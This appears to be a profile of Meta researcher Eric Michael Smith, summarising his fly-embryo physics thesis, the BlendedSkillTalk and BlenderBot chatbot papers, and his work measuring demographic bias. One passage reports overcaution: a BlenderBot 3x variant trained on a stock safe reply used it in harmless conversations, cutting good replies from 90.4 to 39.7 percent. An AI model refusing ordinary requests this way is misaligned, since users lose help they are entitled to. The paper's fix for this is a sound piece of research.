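# Eric Michael Smith: Research on Dialogue, Bias and Safety at Meta

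## From physics to language research at Meta

Eric Michael Smith is a research scientist who joined Facebook, now Meta, in March 2018 and works on language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and can therefore write. Smith's early papers at the company are mostly about chatbots that can converse on any subject. From 2021, a growing share of the papers measure how language models treat people of different ages, religions, genders and other traits. Since 2023, Smith has also co-authored papers on Meta's Llama models and on training such models to behave safely.

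Before all this Smith was a physicist, and the doctoral thesis was about fruit flies.

### Physics and fly embryos

The Org's *Eric Smith*, an undated profile on a site that collects company staff charts, outlines Smith's career. Smith earned a Bachelor of Arts at Columbia University and a PhD in physics at Princeton, and did some early research at Columbia and Cornell. As a graduate research assistant at Princeton, Smith worked on algorithms for audio waveforms and on gene expression in fruit fly embryos. Gene expression is the process by which a cell makes the protein a gene encodes.

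The 2015 thesis is titled *Scaling and Regulation of Gene Expression in the Developing Fly Embryo*. "Scaling" refers to how the pattern of segments stretches with the embryo. Fly embryos vary in length, yet they all develop the same number of segments in the same relative places. Most patterns in nature do not stretch like this. A bigger sand dune, for example, has more ripples of the same width.

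In the fly, the pattern starts with a few proteins whose concentrations vary from the head end to the tail end, and a cell's fate depends on the concentrations around it. Call the distance from the head end x and the length of the embryo L. If scaling is exact, the concentration g of each protein depends only on the fraction x/L:

g(x; L) = Φ(x/L)

Here Φ is one curve for each protein, the same in every embryo, so a stripe that sits 40 percent of the way along a short embryo also sits 40 percent of the way along a long one.

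Nikolić, Antonetti and colleagues tested this equation in *Scale invariance in early embryonic development* (2024), nine years after the thesis. Smith is the seventh of the nine authors, and the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 12 November 2024, according to Princeton's record. The paper cites Smith's thesis as a source for the roughly 4 percent variation in embryo length within a single laboratory strain. It also cites the thesis and a 2013 paper by Feng Liu and others for measurements on large numbers of live embryos.

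The 4 percent makes the test hard. If there were no scaling and a stripe in the middle of the embryo formed at a fixed distance from one end, its relative position would vary by only half of 4 percent, or 2 percent. If cells combined a signal from each end, the error would fall to 2/√2, or about 1.4 percent. A stripe can therefore look well placed without a scaling mechanism, and only measurements finer than 1.4 percent can distinguish the two cases. Nikolić and colleagues measured 21 stripes and 13 other boundaries of gene activity to within about 1 percent, and found that all of them moved in proportion to the embryo's length.

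Most of the gene data came from chemically preserved embryos, and preservation shrinks an embryo by a bit less than 10 percent. Uneven shrinkage cannot explain the differences in length, because lengths varied by 3.7 percent among 610 live embryos and by 3.8 percent among 609 preserved ones. If shrinkage had been the main cause, every stripe would have shifted in proportion automatically, and the result would have been trivial.

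Bicoid, a protein made from material the mother places at the head end, however, does not scale with the embryo's length. In 582 live embryos, its concentration fell with absolute distance from the head end, regardless of how long the embryo was. The scaling must therefore arise later, in the network of genes that responds to Bicoid and the other maternal signals. In the published version, Nikolić and colleagues attribute more than 98 percent of a cell's information about its position to relative position.

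It is hard to tell how much of this rests on Smith's own measurements. The paper cites both the thesis and the 2013 paper for live-embryo data in general, but only the 2013 paper for the two live datasets just described.

Eric Smith is a common name, so the Princeton and Meta researchers could be different people. The PNAS paper lists an "Eric M. Smith" whose only affiliation is Princeton, and the language papers list an "Eric Michael Smith" at Meta. The link between them comes from The Org, a third party. But the middle initial, university, department and work on fruit flies all match, so they are probably the same person.

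### Blue Apron, Facebook and Meta

After Princeton, Smith became a fellow at Insight Data Science, which prepared people with doctorates for data science jobs. Projects there included models to predict school performance and a small web application. Smith then worked as a machine-learning software engineer at Blue Apron, which sells meal kits by post. The Org gives no dates for either position, but both would fit in the roughly two to three years between Smith's thesis and start at Facebook.

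Smith joined Facebook as a research engineer at FAIR (then short for Facebook AI Research), the company's fundamental AI research group, and later became a research scientist in generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The Org dates the later title to March 2018, but it also lists the FAIR job as an earlier one at the same company, so March 2018 is probably when Smith joined. The date of the move from engineer to scientist, or from FAIR to generative AI, is unconfirmed. The profile lists no other groups, not even a responsible-AI team, despite Smith's papers on bias.

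Smith's first papers came quickly. His page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, lists two from November 2018, one on conversing with empathy and the other on rewriting text in a different style.

The most recent evidence of Smith's position is *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching models to recover when their reasoning starts off badly. It lists "Eric Smith" under Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI division that Meta formed in 2025. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and this version is dated 31 August 2026. Three of its nine authors have an asterisk with the note "Work done at Meta", which usually marks people who have since left, and one of the three gives an OpenAI email address. Smith has no asterisk, which suggests, but does not prove, that Smith was still at Meta at the end of August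 2026. The paper does not show whether Smith has stayed since then.

### The public record

The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists Smith's papers under two names. Its page for *Eric Michael Smith* has six papers from 2019 to 2022, and its page for *Eric Smith* has five from 2022 and 2023. The second page also has an empty heading for 2007, which probably belongs to a different Eric Smith.

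The two pages clearly describe the same person. dblp lists twelve conference papers under the full name, including all eleven in the Anthology. The twelfth appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference that the Anthology doesn't cover. dblp lists another seven papers only as preprints, for a total of nineteen. Smith is the first author of six of these and the last author of one.

The order of names on a paper is the best public evidence of who did what. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last has often supervised it. But name order doesn't help with the biggest projects. The 2023 paper on Llama 2 lists 68 authors, mostly in alphabetical order, so Smith's place in the list doesn't show how much Smith contributed.

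The dblp list dates from April 2024 and its newest entry is from November 2023, so it misses the latest work. *Eric Michael Smith*, a profile on Hugging Face, where researchers share models and papers, fills part of the gap. It lists fifteen papers, eleven of which are also on dblp. The other four came out between July 2024 and October 2025. One of them, the paper by Peng and colleagues, is signed "Eric Smith" of Meta Superintelligence Labs, so the profile links that name to the Eric Michael Smith of the earlier work. Together the two lists contain twenty-three papers. The true number may be higher, since the Hugging Face profile leaves out eight that dblp has.

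These papers are good evidence of what Smith has worked on but much weaker evidence of what Smith thinks, because all of them are joint work. When a paper takes a position on bias or the risks of a chatbot, the position belongs to everyone who signed it, and readers can't tell from the text who argued for it and who merely went along.

### Some basic terms

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The same numbers also give a probability for a whole sentence, because the probabilities of its tokens multiply:

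P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here P(w₂ | w₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. Researchers can therefore use a model without having it write anything, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences that differ in a single word. Much of the research on bias depends on such comparisons.

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, so it can run to billions of words, but the model picks up whatever the text contains, including insults and stereotypes.

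A model that has only been pre-trained is also a poor assistant. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model helpful and safe. It often includes training on people's judgments about which of two answers is better.

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples. The term overlaps with "post-training" but is older and broader, and researchers also fine-tune a model just to teach it one skill. One such set of examples, from Smith's early work, contains 25,000 conversations about emotional situations (Anthology, *Eric Michael Smith* page). Human judges found models trained on these conversations more empathetic than models trained only on large amounts of conversation from the internet.

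A classifier takes a text and gives it a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more bad messages but also blocks more harmless ones. Developers use classifiers to filter training data, screen a chatbot's replies and score models in experiments. Classifiers also learn from examples, so they can be biased. In 2022, Smith and four colleagues found biases in a classifier for offensive language.

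Human evaluation means having people judge a model, either by talking to it or by reading and rating its conversations. For chatbots, it is still the standard that automatic scores have to match, because a conversation has no single right answer. It is slow and expensive, and the result can depend on how researchers ask the question. In a 2022 paper listed on the Anthology's *Eric Smith* page, Smith and five co-authors compared five human evaluation methods. No method was best overall, and the best choice depended on which kinds of chatbot the researchers wanted to compare.

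## Building and testing open-domain chatbots

From 2018 to 2023, Smith's dialogue research at FAIR dealt mainly with open-domain chatbots, which can talk about any topic. Y-Lan Boureau co-wrote all nine main papers from these years, and Jason Weston co-wrote six. Assistants have since become general-purpose systems that follow instructions and carry out long tasks, so these chatbots' scores are now only of historical interest.

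*Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020), a position paper, set out the group's aim of building a "superhuman" conversational agent, meaning one that people would on average rather talk to than another human. The agent did not have to pass for a human. The group expected that it would need to keep learning from its conversations, offer engaging content and behave well. They also warned against judging a bot by how long or how often people talk to it, because that may measure habit rather than quality. Smith is one of the paper's sixteen authors, who are listed alphabetically after the first three.

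### Empathy and style

*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of 25,000 conversations about emotional situations. In each, a crowdworker (someone paid online to do small tasks) describes a situation tied to an emotion, such as pride or anger, and another responds with sympathy. The group trained models on the dataset and later used it again for BlenderBot and BlenderBot 3.

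Smith was then first author of two papers on controlling the tone of generated text. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Style Transfer* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico et al., 2019) describes a system that rewrites text to convey a different sentiment. Most such systems could only switch between a few fixed categories, such as positive and negative. This one worked with more than 20 sentiments and represented each as a set of numbers, so it could also rewrite text to convey a sentiment that was not in its training data.

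Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, moved from rewriting to replying, and from about 20 sentiments to 217 styles, such as "curious" and "casual". Their best method was also the simplest. They took a model with 2.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and fine-tuned it on conversations with the name of a style added after the text so far. The reply that followed was in that style, so the model learned to use the label in its predictions. If x is the conversation, s the style label and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the reply, the model computes

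P(yₜ | x, s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

for every token that could come next. If a developer replaces "curious" with "casual", the same conversation gives different probabilities and usually a different reply.

Only one dataset had the style labels, and its conversations were all about photographs, so a model trained on it alone kept referring to pictures that weren't there. Smith and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on that dataset and used it to label conversations that weren't about photographs.

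They compared this method with two others. One retrieved an existing reply and restyled it. The other left the chatbot unchanged and used a style classifier to adjust its internal activity several times before each token, which avoided retraining but made replies much slower. Fine-tuning with labels matched the target style most often. In an early test on conversations about photographs, the classifier recognised the intended style in 16.7 percent of the fine-tuned chatbot's replies, against 15.8 percent with retrieval. Random guessing among 217 styles would be right less than 0.5 percent of the time, and the classifier identified the style of only 13.0 percent of the human-written test replies. It was good enough to rank the methods, but its scores don't show how often a person would recognise the style. According to *Navigating the Synchrony-Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (2025),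 modern systems can control style finely, and the harder question is how to govern its use.

### BlendedSkillTalk

By 2020 researchers had separate datasets for separate conversational skills, and a model trained on one tended to be weak at the others. Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Put it All Together*, tried to combine three of them:

- **Talking about oneself.** In ConvAI2, pairs of crowdworkers get to know each other, each playing a persona made up of a few sentences such as "I have a pet hamster."
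- **Knowledge.** In Wizard of Wikipedia, conversations draw on Wikipedia articles about some 1,250 topics.
- **Empathy.** This came from EmpatheticDialogues.

They collected BlendedSkillTalk to test the combination on conversations that used all three skills. Two crowdworkers, each with a short persona, continued a conversation from a pair of opening messages taken from one of the three datasets. The "guided" speaker also saw three suggested replies, one from a model trained on each skill, and could use, edit or ignore them. The suggestions were meant to stop people from settling into one mode, such as swapping facts. Guided speakers took them up in only 20.5 percent of their messages, so people wrote most of the text themselves.

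The paper reports about 5,000 conversations, which fits the training set alone. The total is 6,808 with the validation and test sets. Crowdworkers labelled over 700 of the conversations for four modes, with personal talk split into background and past situations. Just over 70 percent of the labelled conversations contained at least three modes.

All the models in the study chose their replies from a set of human-written ones. Smith and colleagues tried three main ways to blend the skills. They fine-tuned a model on BlendedSkillTalk alone, trained one model on the three single-skill datasets together, and used a classifier to pick which of three separate models gave each reply.

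Joint training taught the model to talk about itself whenever a conversation began with a persona, because only the ConvAI2 conversations came with personas. BlendedSkillTalk always has personas, and on it the model took 64.4 percent of its replies from ConvAI2 and only 11.3 percent from Wizard of Wikipedia. The fix was to add a persona and a topic to every training conversation that lacked one, so that neither indicated which skill to use. The shares then became 38.9 and 29.4 percent, with 31.6 percent from EmpatheticDialogues.

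The table gives the results with this fix. The second column shows how often a model ranked the real next message first among a set of candidates from BlendedSkillTalk. The ratings come from people who chatted with the models, in at least 100 conversations per model.

| Training | Real reply ranked first | Empathy (1–5) | Overall (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 only | 76.8% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia only | 67.5% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
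| EmpatheticDialogues only | 69.0% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| BlendedSkillTalk only | 79.2% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Three models and a classifier | 71.9% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| One model, three skills | 80.1% | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| One model, three skills, then BlendedSkillTalk | 83.8% | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The ratings have a margin of error of 0.2 to 0.3, so the top three overall scores are too close to separate, but all three are clearly higher than those of the single-skill models. A system that chose among the three separate models at random scored only 2.7 overall, so using each skill at the right time mattered as well as having it. The single model with the extra BlendedSkillTalk training was less than a third of the size of the three-model system.

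### BlenderBot

Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) used this training data to build BlenderBot, which they released the same month in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. Smith is the tenth of the paper's twelve authors. BlenderBot came in three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. Its main versions generated their own replies. The two larger models were first trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments. Roller and colleagues then fine-tuned all three on BlendedSkillTalk and the three single-skill datasets.

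BlenderBot's main rival was Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that Google had announced earlier that year. Google had not released Meena, so Roller and colleagues showed crowdworkers published logs of its conversations beside BlenderBot's. The raters chose the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot 75 percent of the time when asked whom they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation, and 65 percent of the time when asked which speaker sounded more human. Meena had already beaten several other chatbots, including DialoGPT, Mitsuku and XiaoIce, in its developers' tests, but the BlenderBot team did not compare BlenderBot with those directly.

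Model size explains little of this win. The 9.4-billion-parameter version scored 67 percent on the first question, slightly worse than the middle one. Without the fine-tuning, the middle version scored only 53 percent. With the fine-tuning but without a 20-token minimum for replies, it tied with Meena at 50 percent, apparently because people found short replies dull.

The comparison between Meena and BlenderBot wasn't quite fair to either chatbot. Meena's developers had removed some toxic conversations from the logs, which probably helped Meena. But its human partners were employees who knew which bot they were talking to, while BlenderBot's were crowdworkers, and this could have changed the conversations in ways that are hard to correct for.

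When raters compared chatbot conversations with logs of two humans chatting, they preferred BlenderBot 49 percent of the time and Meena 28 percent. Roller and colleagues rejected the conclusion that BlenderBot had almost reached the goal of the position paper, because the conversations lasted about 14 turns, began with "Hi!" and rarely went beyond small talk, which hid most of the bot's faults. It could take in only 128 tokens of the conversation at a time, it sometimes contradicted itself, and it claimed to own a dog if its partner did. It also used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times in 100 conversations, compared with 6 times in 100 human ones, but a rater who sees one short chat at a time won't notice the repetition.

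Fine-tuning also made the bot less offensive. When the smallest model replied to Reddit threads, a safety classifier flagged 17.8 percent of its replies before fine-tuning and 9.5 percent after. The crowdworkers who wrote the fine-tuning data had instructions to avoid toxic language, and the model learned to avoid it from their examples.

### Five ways to judge a chatbot

If a short test can make a forgetful bot look nearly human, the test itself needs study. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five methods:

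- **Single-model, per turn:** a person chats with one bot and marks each reply as good or not.
- **Single-model, per dialogue:** the person rates the bot from 1 to 5 at the end.
- **Pairwise, per turn:** two bots each propose a reply at every turn, the person picks the better one, and the conversation continues from it.
- **Pairwise, per dialogue:** a person reads two finished conversations, each between a human and a different bot, and picks the better bot.
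- **Pairwise, self-chat:** the same, except that each bot has talked to itself.

They used each method to compare the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three weaker versions: one with no minimum reply length, one with 90 million parameters, and one trained on Reddit but not fine-tuned. The table shows how often BlenderBot won. The ranges cover three questions: which bot people preferred, which seemed more human and which was more interesting.

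| Method | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model, per turn | 52–60% | 52–59% | 60–64% |
| Single-model, per dialogue | 58–65% | 60–66% | 70–73% |
| Pairwise, per turn | 74–84% | 49–55% | 85–93% |
| Pairwise, per dialogue | 77–85% | 56–61% | 54–70% |
| Pairwise, self-chat | 73–83% | 55–57% | 61–66% |

Each column has a different winner, and Smith and colleagues offered a reason for each. A difference in length is obvious when two replies or conversations are shown side by side, but easy to miss when a rater sees only one bot. Without fine-tuning, a model's replies often don't fit what its partner has just said. Someone talking to the model notices this at once, but someone reading the conversation afterwards may not. The two sizes of BlenderBot differed so little that the gap only showed over a whole conversation.

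Mixing ratings from different methods gave a compromise that performed worse than the best single method in some cases. The paper also reports signs that people's final scores depend more on the last few replies than on the early ones. Collecting the ratings for one pairwise comparison on one question took about six hours of paid work, so it is impractical for a research group to run every method every time.

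Smith and colleagues assumed that BlenderBot was the better model and treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. This is a weakness in the design, because if people shown two replies side by side simply prefer the longer one, the pairwise methods would score well in the first column whether or not longer replies make for better conversation. The study also compared only three pairs of models, so it is better evidence that the choice of method matters than that any one method is best.

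### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, built on OPT-175B, a language model Meta had released earlier. Smith is the fifth of eighteen authors, after four joint first authors.

BlenderBot 3, like BlenderBot 2, could search the internet and remember what a user had told it, but it divided the work into more steps. The same model did every step except the search itself. A code in its input indicated the current step, much as a style label had set the earlier model's tone. For each message, the model first decided whether to search and whether to consult its memory. If it chose to search, it wrote a query and copied a useful passage from the documents a search engine returned. It then wrote a reply based on that passage and any stored memory. It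 also saved short notes, such as "I have a black cat", for later.

In short conversations with crowdworkers, 46.4 percent of BlenderBot 3's replies showed knowledge, up from 14.7 percent for the first BlenderBot and 22.9 percent for the second. Only 2.1 percent contained factual errors, compared with 5.1 percent for the first and 3.1 percent for the second. However, 88.1 percent of its replies were rated engaging, down from 93.9 percent for the first. On questions about current events, raters found its answers more up to date than those of OpenAI's InstructGPT 82 percent of the time, but they found InstructGPT's answers slightly more sensible and the two models about equally accurate.

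The public version had several layers of protection:

- Part of the training taught the model to recover gracefully after an offensive remark.
- A separate safety classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's message and the bot's reply, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe.
- Prepared messages covered self-harm and medical topics such as covid.
- Users could report whatever got through.

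Shuster and colleagues published examples of conversations that got past the filters. They had also tested the model without its outer protections, including for demographic bias. When unsafe messages were written to provoke the model, at least one checking tool flagged 27.8 percent of its replies, compared with 16.1 percent for the original BlenderBot. The model did better than the original on the three milder tests.

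After the launch, the press criticised BlenderBot 3 for offensive replies. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later reported Meta's figures for 227,637 conversations up to 17 November 2022. Users had marked about 0.1 percent of the bot's messages as inappropriate, but that figure is too low because most users never rated anything. Crowdworkers who judged a sample for the study found 1.1 percent inappropriate. At that rate, the total would be roughly 30,000 of the bot's 2.8 million messages.

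Users behaved worse than the bot. Crowdworkers judged 10.3 percent of human messages inappropriate, and the researchers classed about a quarter of conversations as "adversarial" because the users were so hostile. In those conversations, 2.4 percent of the bot's messages were inappropriate, compared with 0.6 percent in the rest. Xu and colleagues suspected that publicity had played a part. In a small trial before the launch, users were much less hostile and rarely brought up divisive politics or Meta, but many did afterwards. Xu and colleagues also defended the release, saying that its purpose was to collect failures for researchers to study and that a banner warned users the model had problems. This is a fair defence of a research project, but some users still received offensive replies.

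### Learning from users

Xu and colleagues, with Smith again as fifth author, used these conversations to train an improved version, BlenderBot 3x. Adding all the human messages to the training data of a small version of the model made its replies worse, so they could not simply have the model imitate its users.

Instead they trained a classifier, which they called a reward model, to predict whether a person would judge a reply good or bad. Trained only on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, it was 80.7 percent accurate. Some users voted carelessly or maliciously, and removing people whose votes often disagreed with the classifier's predictions raised accuracy to 82.0 percent. Accuracy was much higher with crowdworkers' judgments, at 88.8 percent on their own and 89.2 percent combined with the cleaned-up votes.

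The reward model then labelled the bot's past replies. Standard training made the good replies more probable. For bad replies, a method called Cringe loss compared each token with another that the model was likely to produce, and shifted probability to the alternative. The new model then wrote more replies for the reward model to label, and the cycle repeated. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4 percent of replies good, up from 85.3 percent for BlenderBot 3. The test used only conversations with safe content, so it did not measure how the model behaves under attack. Users of the public site also liked more of its messages (3.47 percent against 2.12 percent), though few of them voted.

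The model needed separate training for safety, because learning from good and bad replies did not make it safer in experiments with a 3-billion-parameter version. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 percent. Teaching the model one stock reply for sensitive subjects raised this share above 99 percent, but the model then used the stock reply in harmless conversations too, and the share of replies that the reward model rated good fell from 90.4 to 39.7 percent. The solution was to vary the safe replies, tie them to the topic, and train the model not to use them in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies stayed above 99 percent, and the share of good replies returned to 90.4 percent.

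Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the newer Llama on BlenderBot 3's original training tasks. The 65-billion-parameter version gave good replies 75.8 percent of the time, well below BlenderBot 3's rate. They suggested this was because Llama was smaller and had less dialogue in its pre-training data.

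## Measuring demographic bias in language models

BlenderBot could learn from its training data to treat some people differently from others. In 2021 Smith began to measure such differences, at first with Adina Williams, another researcher at FAIR. They asked whether a chatbot talks differently to someone called Sarah than to someone called Josh.

### The Martha study

Smith and Williams (2021), in *Hi, my name is Martha*, had two copies of BlenderBot talk to each other for twelve turns. Each copy had a random persona, and the first speaker opened with "Hi! My name is" and a name from a list. Smith and Williams then looked across roughly a million conversations for anything that changed with the name. They counted any measurable difference as bias, whether or not it did harm.

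The bots used words such as "mom", "mall" and "fashion" unusually often after women's names, and "finance", "poker" and "engineering" after men's names. The jobs they mentioned also tended to follow the gender split of the American workforce, with a correlation of 0.58.

To reduce the bias to a single number, Smith and Williams used a classifier that guesses a speaker's gender from each message. If names made no difference, it would be right half the time, so they measured bias as how far its accuracy exceeded 50 percent. This was 1.40 percentage points for the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, 0.20 for a version with 400 million parameters and 0.57 for one with 90 million. The largest model was the most biased, but bias did not rise steadily with size. These figures are small, but they would understate the bias if the classifier was weak.

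A longer list of 732 names covered race and ethnicity as well as gender. When the second bot's first reply called a name "interesting", 64 percent of the names were typically Asian American or Pacific Islander, 35 percent were typically Black and none were typically white. Some other patterns came from a single name. The phrase "real name" went with Black names 96 percent of the time, but over 90 percent of its uses were replies to "Prince", which the bot associated with the musician. The bot also often answered "Martha" with "WHY DID YOU SAY THAT NAME", which presumably gave the paper its title.

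Smith and Williams tried three remedies, each of which fine-tuned BlenderBot on its own conversations. Name scrambling replaced the first speaker's name with a random one, so that the name no longer predicted the rest of the conversation. Controlled generation labeled each training message as gendered or neutral and then had the model generate neutral messages, much as Smith's earlier work had controlled style. The labels came either from the gender classifier or from a count of words more common with one gender. Unlikelihood training directly lowered the probability of such words, either one token at a time or across whole replies the model had written.

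| Model | Bias after names (points) | Difference in word use | Bias after other introductions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 1.40 | 0.098 | 2.92 |
| Fine-tuning with no remedy | 1.10 | 0.103 | 2.47 |
| Name scrambling | 0.15 | 0.035 | 2.32 |
| Control, labels from classifier | 0.89 | 0.215 | 2.85 |
| Control, labels from word counts | 0.12 | 0.150 | 1.75 |
| Unlikelihood, single tokens | 1.10 | 0.108 | 1.99 |
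| Unlikelihood, whole replies | 0.34 | 0.074 | 1.26 |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because fine-tuning lowered the bias a little even without a remedy. Name scrambling worked very well for names but barely helped when the speaker gave an adjective and a gendered noun, such as "I am an elderly woman" (last column). Unlikelihood training on whole replies generalized best to these descriptions, but it raised the share of offensive messages from 0.23 to 0.35 percent, and crowdworkers found the first speaker more human than the original only 44 percent of the time. They slightly preferred the model with labels from word counts, but its vocabulary differed more between men's and women's names than the original's did.

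Smith and Williams therefore recommended choosing a remedy based on how the model will be used. They also acknowledged that names are only a rough guide to identity. Their name lists treat gender as binary and use American racial categories, but people of every gender and many backgrounds have a name like Kim.

### Building HolisticBias

Names reveal little about disability, body type or sexual orientation. In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) therefore built HolisticBias, a dataset that states the identity outright. It has 594 descriptors, words or phrases such as "Deaf", "Catholic" and "with a PhD", grouped under 13 demographic axes. One axis consists of nonsense words, such as "blicket", which show how a model handles a word it has never seen. The other twelve include age, religion, political views and social class.

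The researchers brainstormed terms for each axis. They then searched for related words with a program that finds words used in similar contexts and with a database of synonyms and antonyms. More than two dozen people added terms or commented on the list, including experts on racial justice and disability language and members of Black, Latinx, LGBTQ+ and other communities. Some marked terms they considered dated or disputed. Smith and colleagues kept many of these, including "handicapped", because users may type them and training data contains them. They left out outright slurs, which a simple blocklist can catch.

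Each test sentence combines a descriptor, one of 30 nouns for a person and one of 26 templates. For example, the descriptor "who is hard of hearing", the noun "woman" and the template "I'm [NOUN PHRASE]." produce "I'm a woman who is hard of hearing." If a researcher changes only the descriptor, any systematic change in the model's response must come from that change.

All possible combinations would make 594 × 30 × 26 = 463,320 sentences. The actual total is 459,758, because seven descriptors, such as "Latina" and "Latino", only go with nouns of one gender.

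BlenderBot 2 answered the example sentence with "I'm sorry to hear that" and added that the speaker could surely still enjoy hiking. It also said it was sorry to hear that someone was "an autistic dad". "I'm sorry to hear that" became the paper's title because replying this way treats an identity as a misfortune. Of the replies to the 20 disability-related descriptors with the strongest bias, 30.3 percent contained "I'm sorry to hear". Other replies expressed confusion, for example about what "non-binary" meant.

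### Two measures of bias

The first measure, Likelihood Bias, uses perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text less expected. For a sentence of n tokens,

perplexity = P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

Smith and colleagues compared pairs of descriptors from the same axis. They put both descriptors into the same template with various nouns and tested statistically whether one set of sentences tended to have higher perplexity. Likelihood Bias is the share of pairs for which the test found a difference. With the template "I love [PLURAL NOUN PHRASE].", GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, scored 75 percent on disability and 38 percent on nationality. BlenderBot 2 scored 80 percent and 54 percent on the same axes.

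These percentages are hard to interpret. A model may assign a descriptor a low probability only because the word is rare, and with enough sentences the test will detect even a tiny difference. The measure shows where a model distinguishes between groups, but not whether the distinction is harmful.

Full Gen Bias, the second measure, deals with what the model writes. Each model produced at least 240,000 replies, and the classifier from Smith's earlier style research gave every reply a probability for each of its 217 styles. Before this step, the researchers replaced any mention of the descriptor with "left-handed", so that the word itself would not sway the classifier. Let p̄(t, d, s) be the average probability of style s in replies to template t with descriptor d. Then

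Full Gen Bias = (1/T) Σₜ Σₛ Var_d[p̄(t, d, s)]

where T is the number of templates and Var_d is the variance across descriptors. If a model replied in the same mix of styles whoever it was talking to, the score would be zero.

Multiplied by 1,000, the scores were 3.04 for Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT, 7.46 for the smaller BlenderBot 2 and 8.89 for the larger one. The larger BlenderBot 2 scored higher than the smaller one because it varied more in styles other than sympathy, especially envy, curiosity and confusion. Sympathy contributed only 2.77 to its score, compared with 4.08 to the smaller model's, although a caption in the paper describes larger models as more biased, "particularly regarding their levels of sympathy".

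Smith and colleagues also ran the sentences through a classifier for offensive language. For the template "I'm [NOUN PHRASE].", the average probability of being offensive was between 20 and 30 percent for sentences containing "gay" and almost zero for those containing "with a PhD". A developer who used a strict threshold could therefore block people for describing themselves.

### Trying to reduce the bias

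To reduce the differences, Smith and colleagues looked for replies in the style that a model typically used for one descriptor but not for others. If p is the list of a reply's style probabilities, m_d the average list for descriptor d and m̄ the average for all descriptors, the reply's bias value is

b = (p − m̄) · (m_d − m̄)

A reply to a descriptor scores high if it differs from the overall average in the same direction as the typical reply to that descriptor. The researchers labelled replies above a threshold "bias" and the rest "no_bias", fine-tuned the model on the labelled replies, and then used the "no_bias" label to generate new ones.

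Full Gen Bias fell by 13 percent for DialoGPT and 24 percent for the larger BlenderBot 2. Fine-tuning BlenderBot 2 without the labels raised its score from 8.89 to 10.82, so the labels probably reduced bias by more than 24 percent. The contribution from sympathy fell by more than half, and "I'm sorry to hear" appeared in 19.4 percent of replies to the 20 disability-related descriptors, down from 30.3 percent.

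As side effects of the tuning, the contributions from envy and hate increased, and the share of replies that the offensiveness classifier flagged rose from 13.0 to 14.2 percent. This may be partly because the model more often repeated the user's sentence word for word. When the sentence expressed hatred of people "who are deaf", the tuned model repeated it every time, compared with 25 percent of the time before tuning.

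The goal itself also has a problem, because some differences are appropriate, such as showing sympathy to someone who has just lost a job. Smith and colleagues recognised this and presented the method as a demonstration that was not ready for widespread use.

### Rewriting the training data

Another way to weaken stereotypes is to change the text a model learns from. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), Qian, Ross and colleagues, with Smith as fourth author, collected 98,583 pairs of passages in which crowdworkers had changed a person's gender, race or age and kept the rest of the meaning. They used these to train a model that makes such changes automatically, such as changing "women like shopping" to "men like shopping" or Queen Victoria to King Victor. They then used it to rewrite the training data of RoBERTa, a widely used language model, and trained a new version called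 FairBERTa. FairBERTa was about as accurate as the original on standard language tasks, but the results on bias were mixed. On HolisticBias, the share of descriptor pairs that the model treated differently fell from 40.6 to 35.7 percent for gender but rose from 36.4 to 41.7 percent for age. For race, HolisticBias showed a slight improvement, while CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences with more and less stereotyped wording, showed a worsening.

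### ROBBIE and conflicting measures

*ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023), with Smith as last author, compared six tests on five families of models: GPT-2, OPT, BlenderBot 3, BLOOM and the first LLaMA. Together the tests covered 12 demographic axes. In each test, a model continues a piece of text and a classifier checks the continuation for toxicity or, in two of the tests, for disrespect towards the person described. One of those two tests, HolisticBiasR, puts phrases from HolisticBias into templates from the older Regard test, producing prompts such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as".

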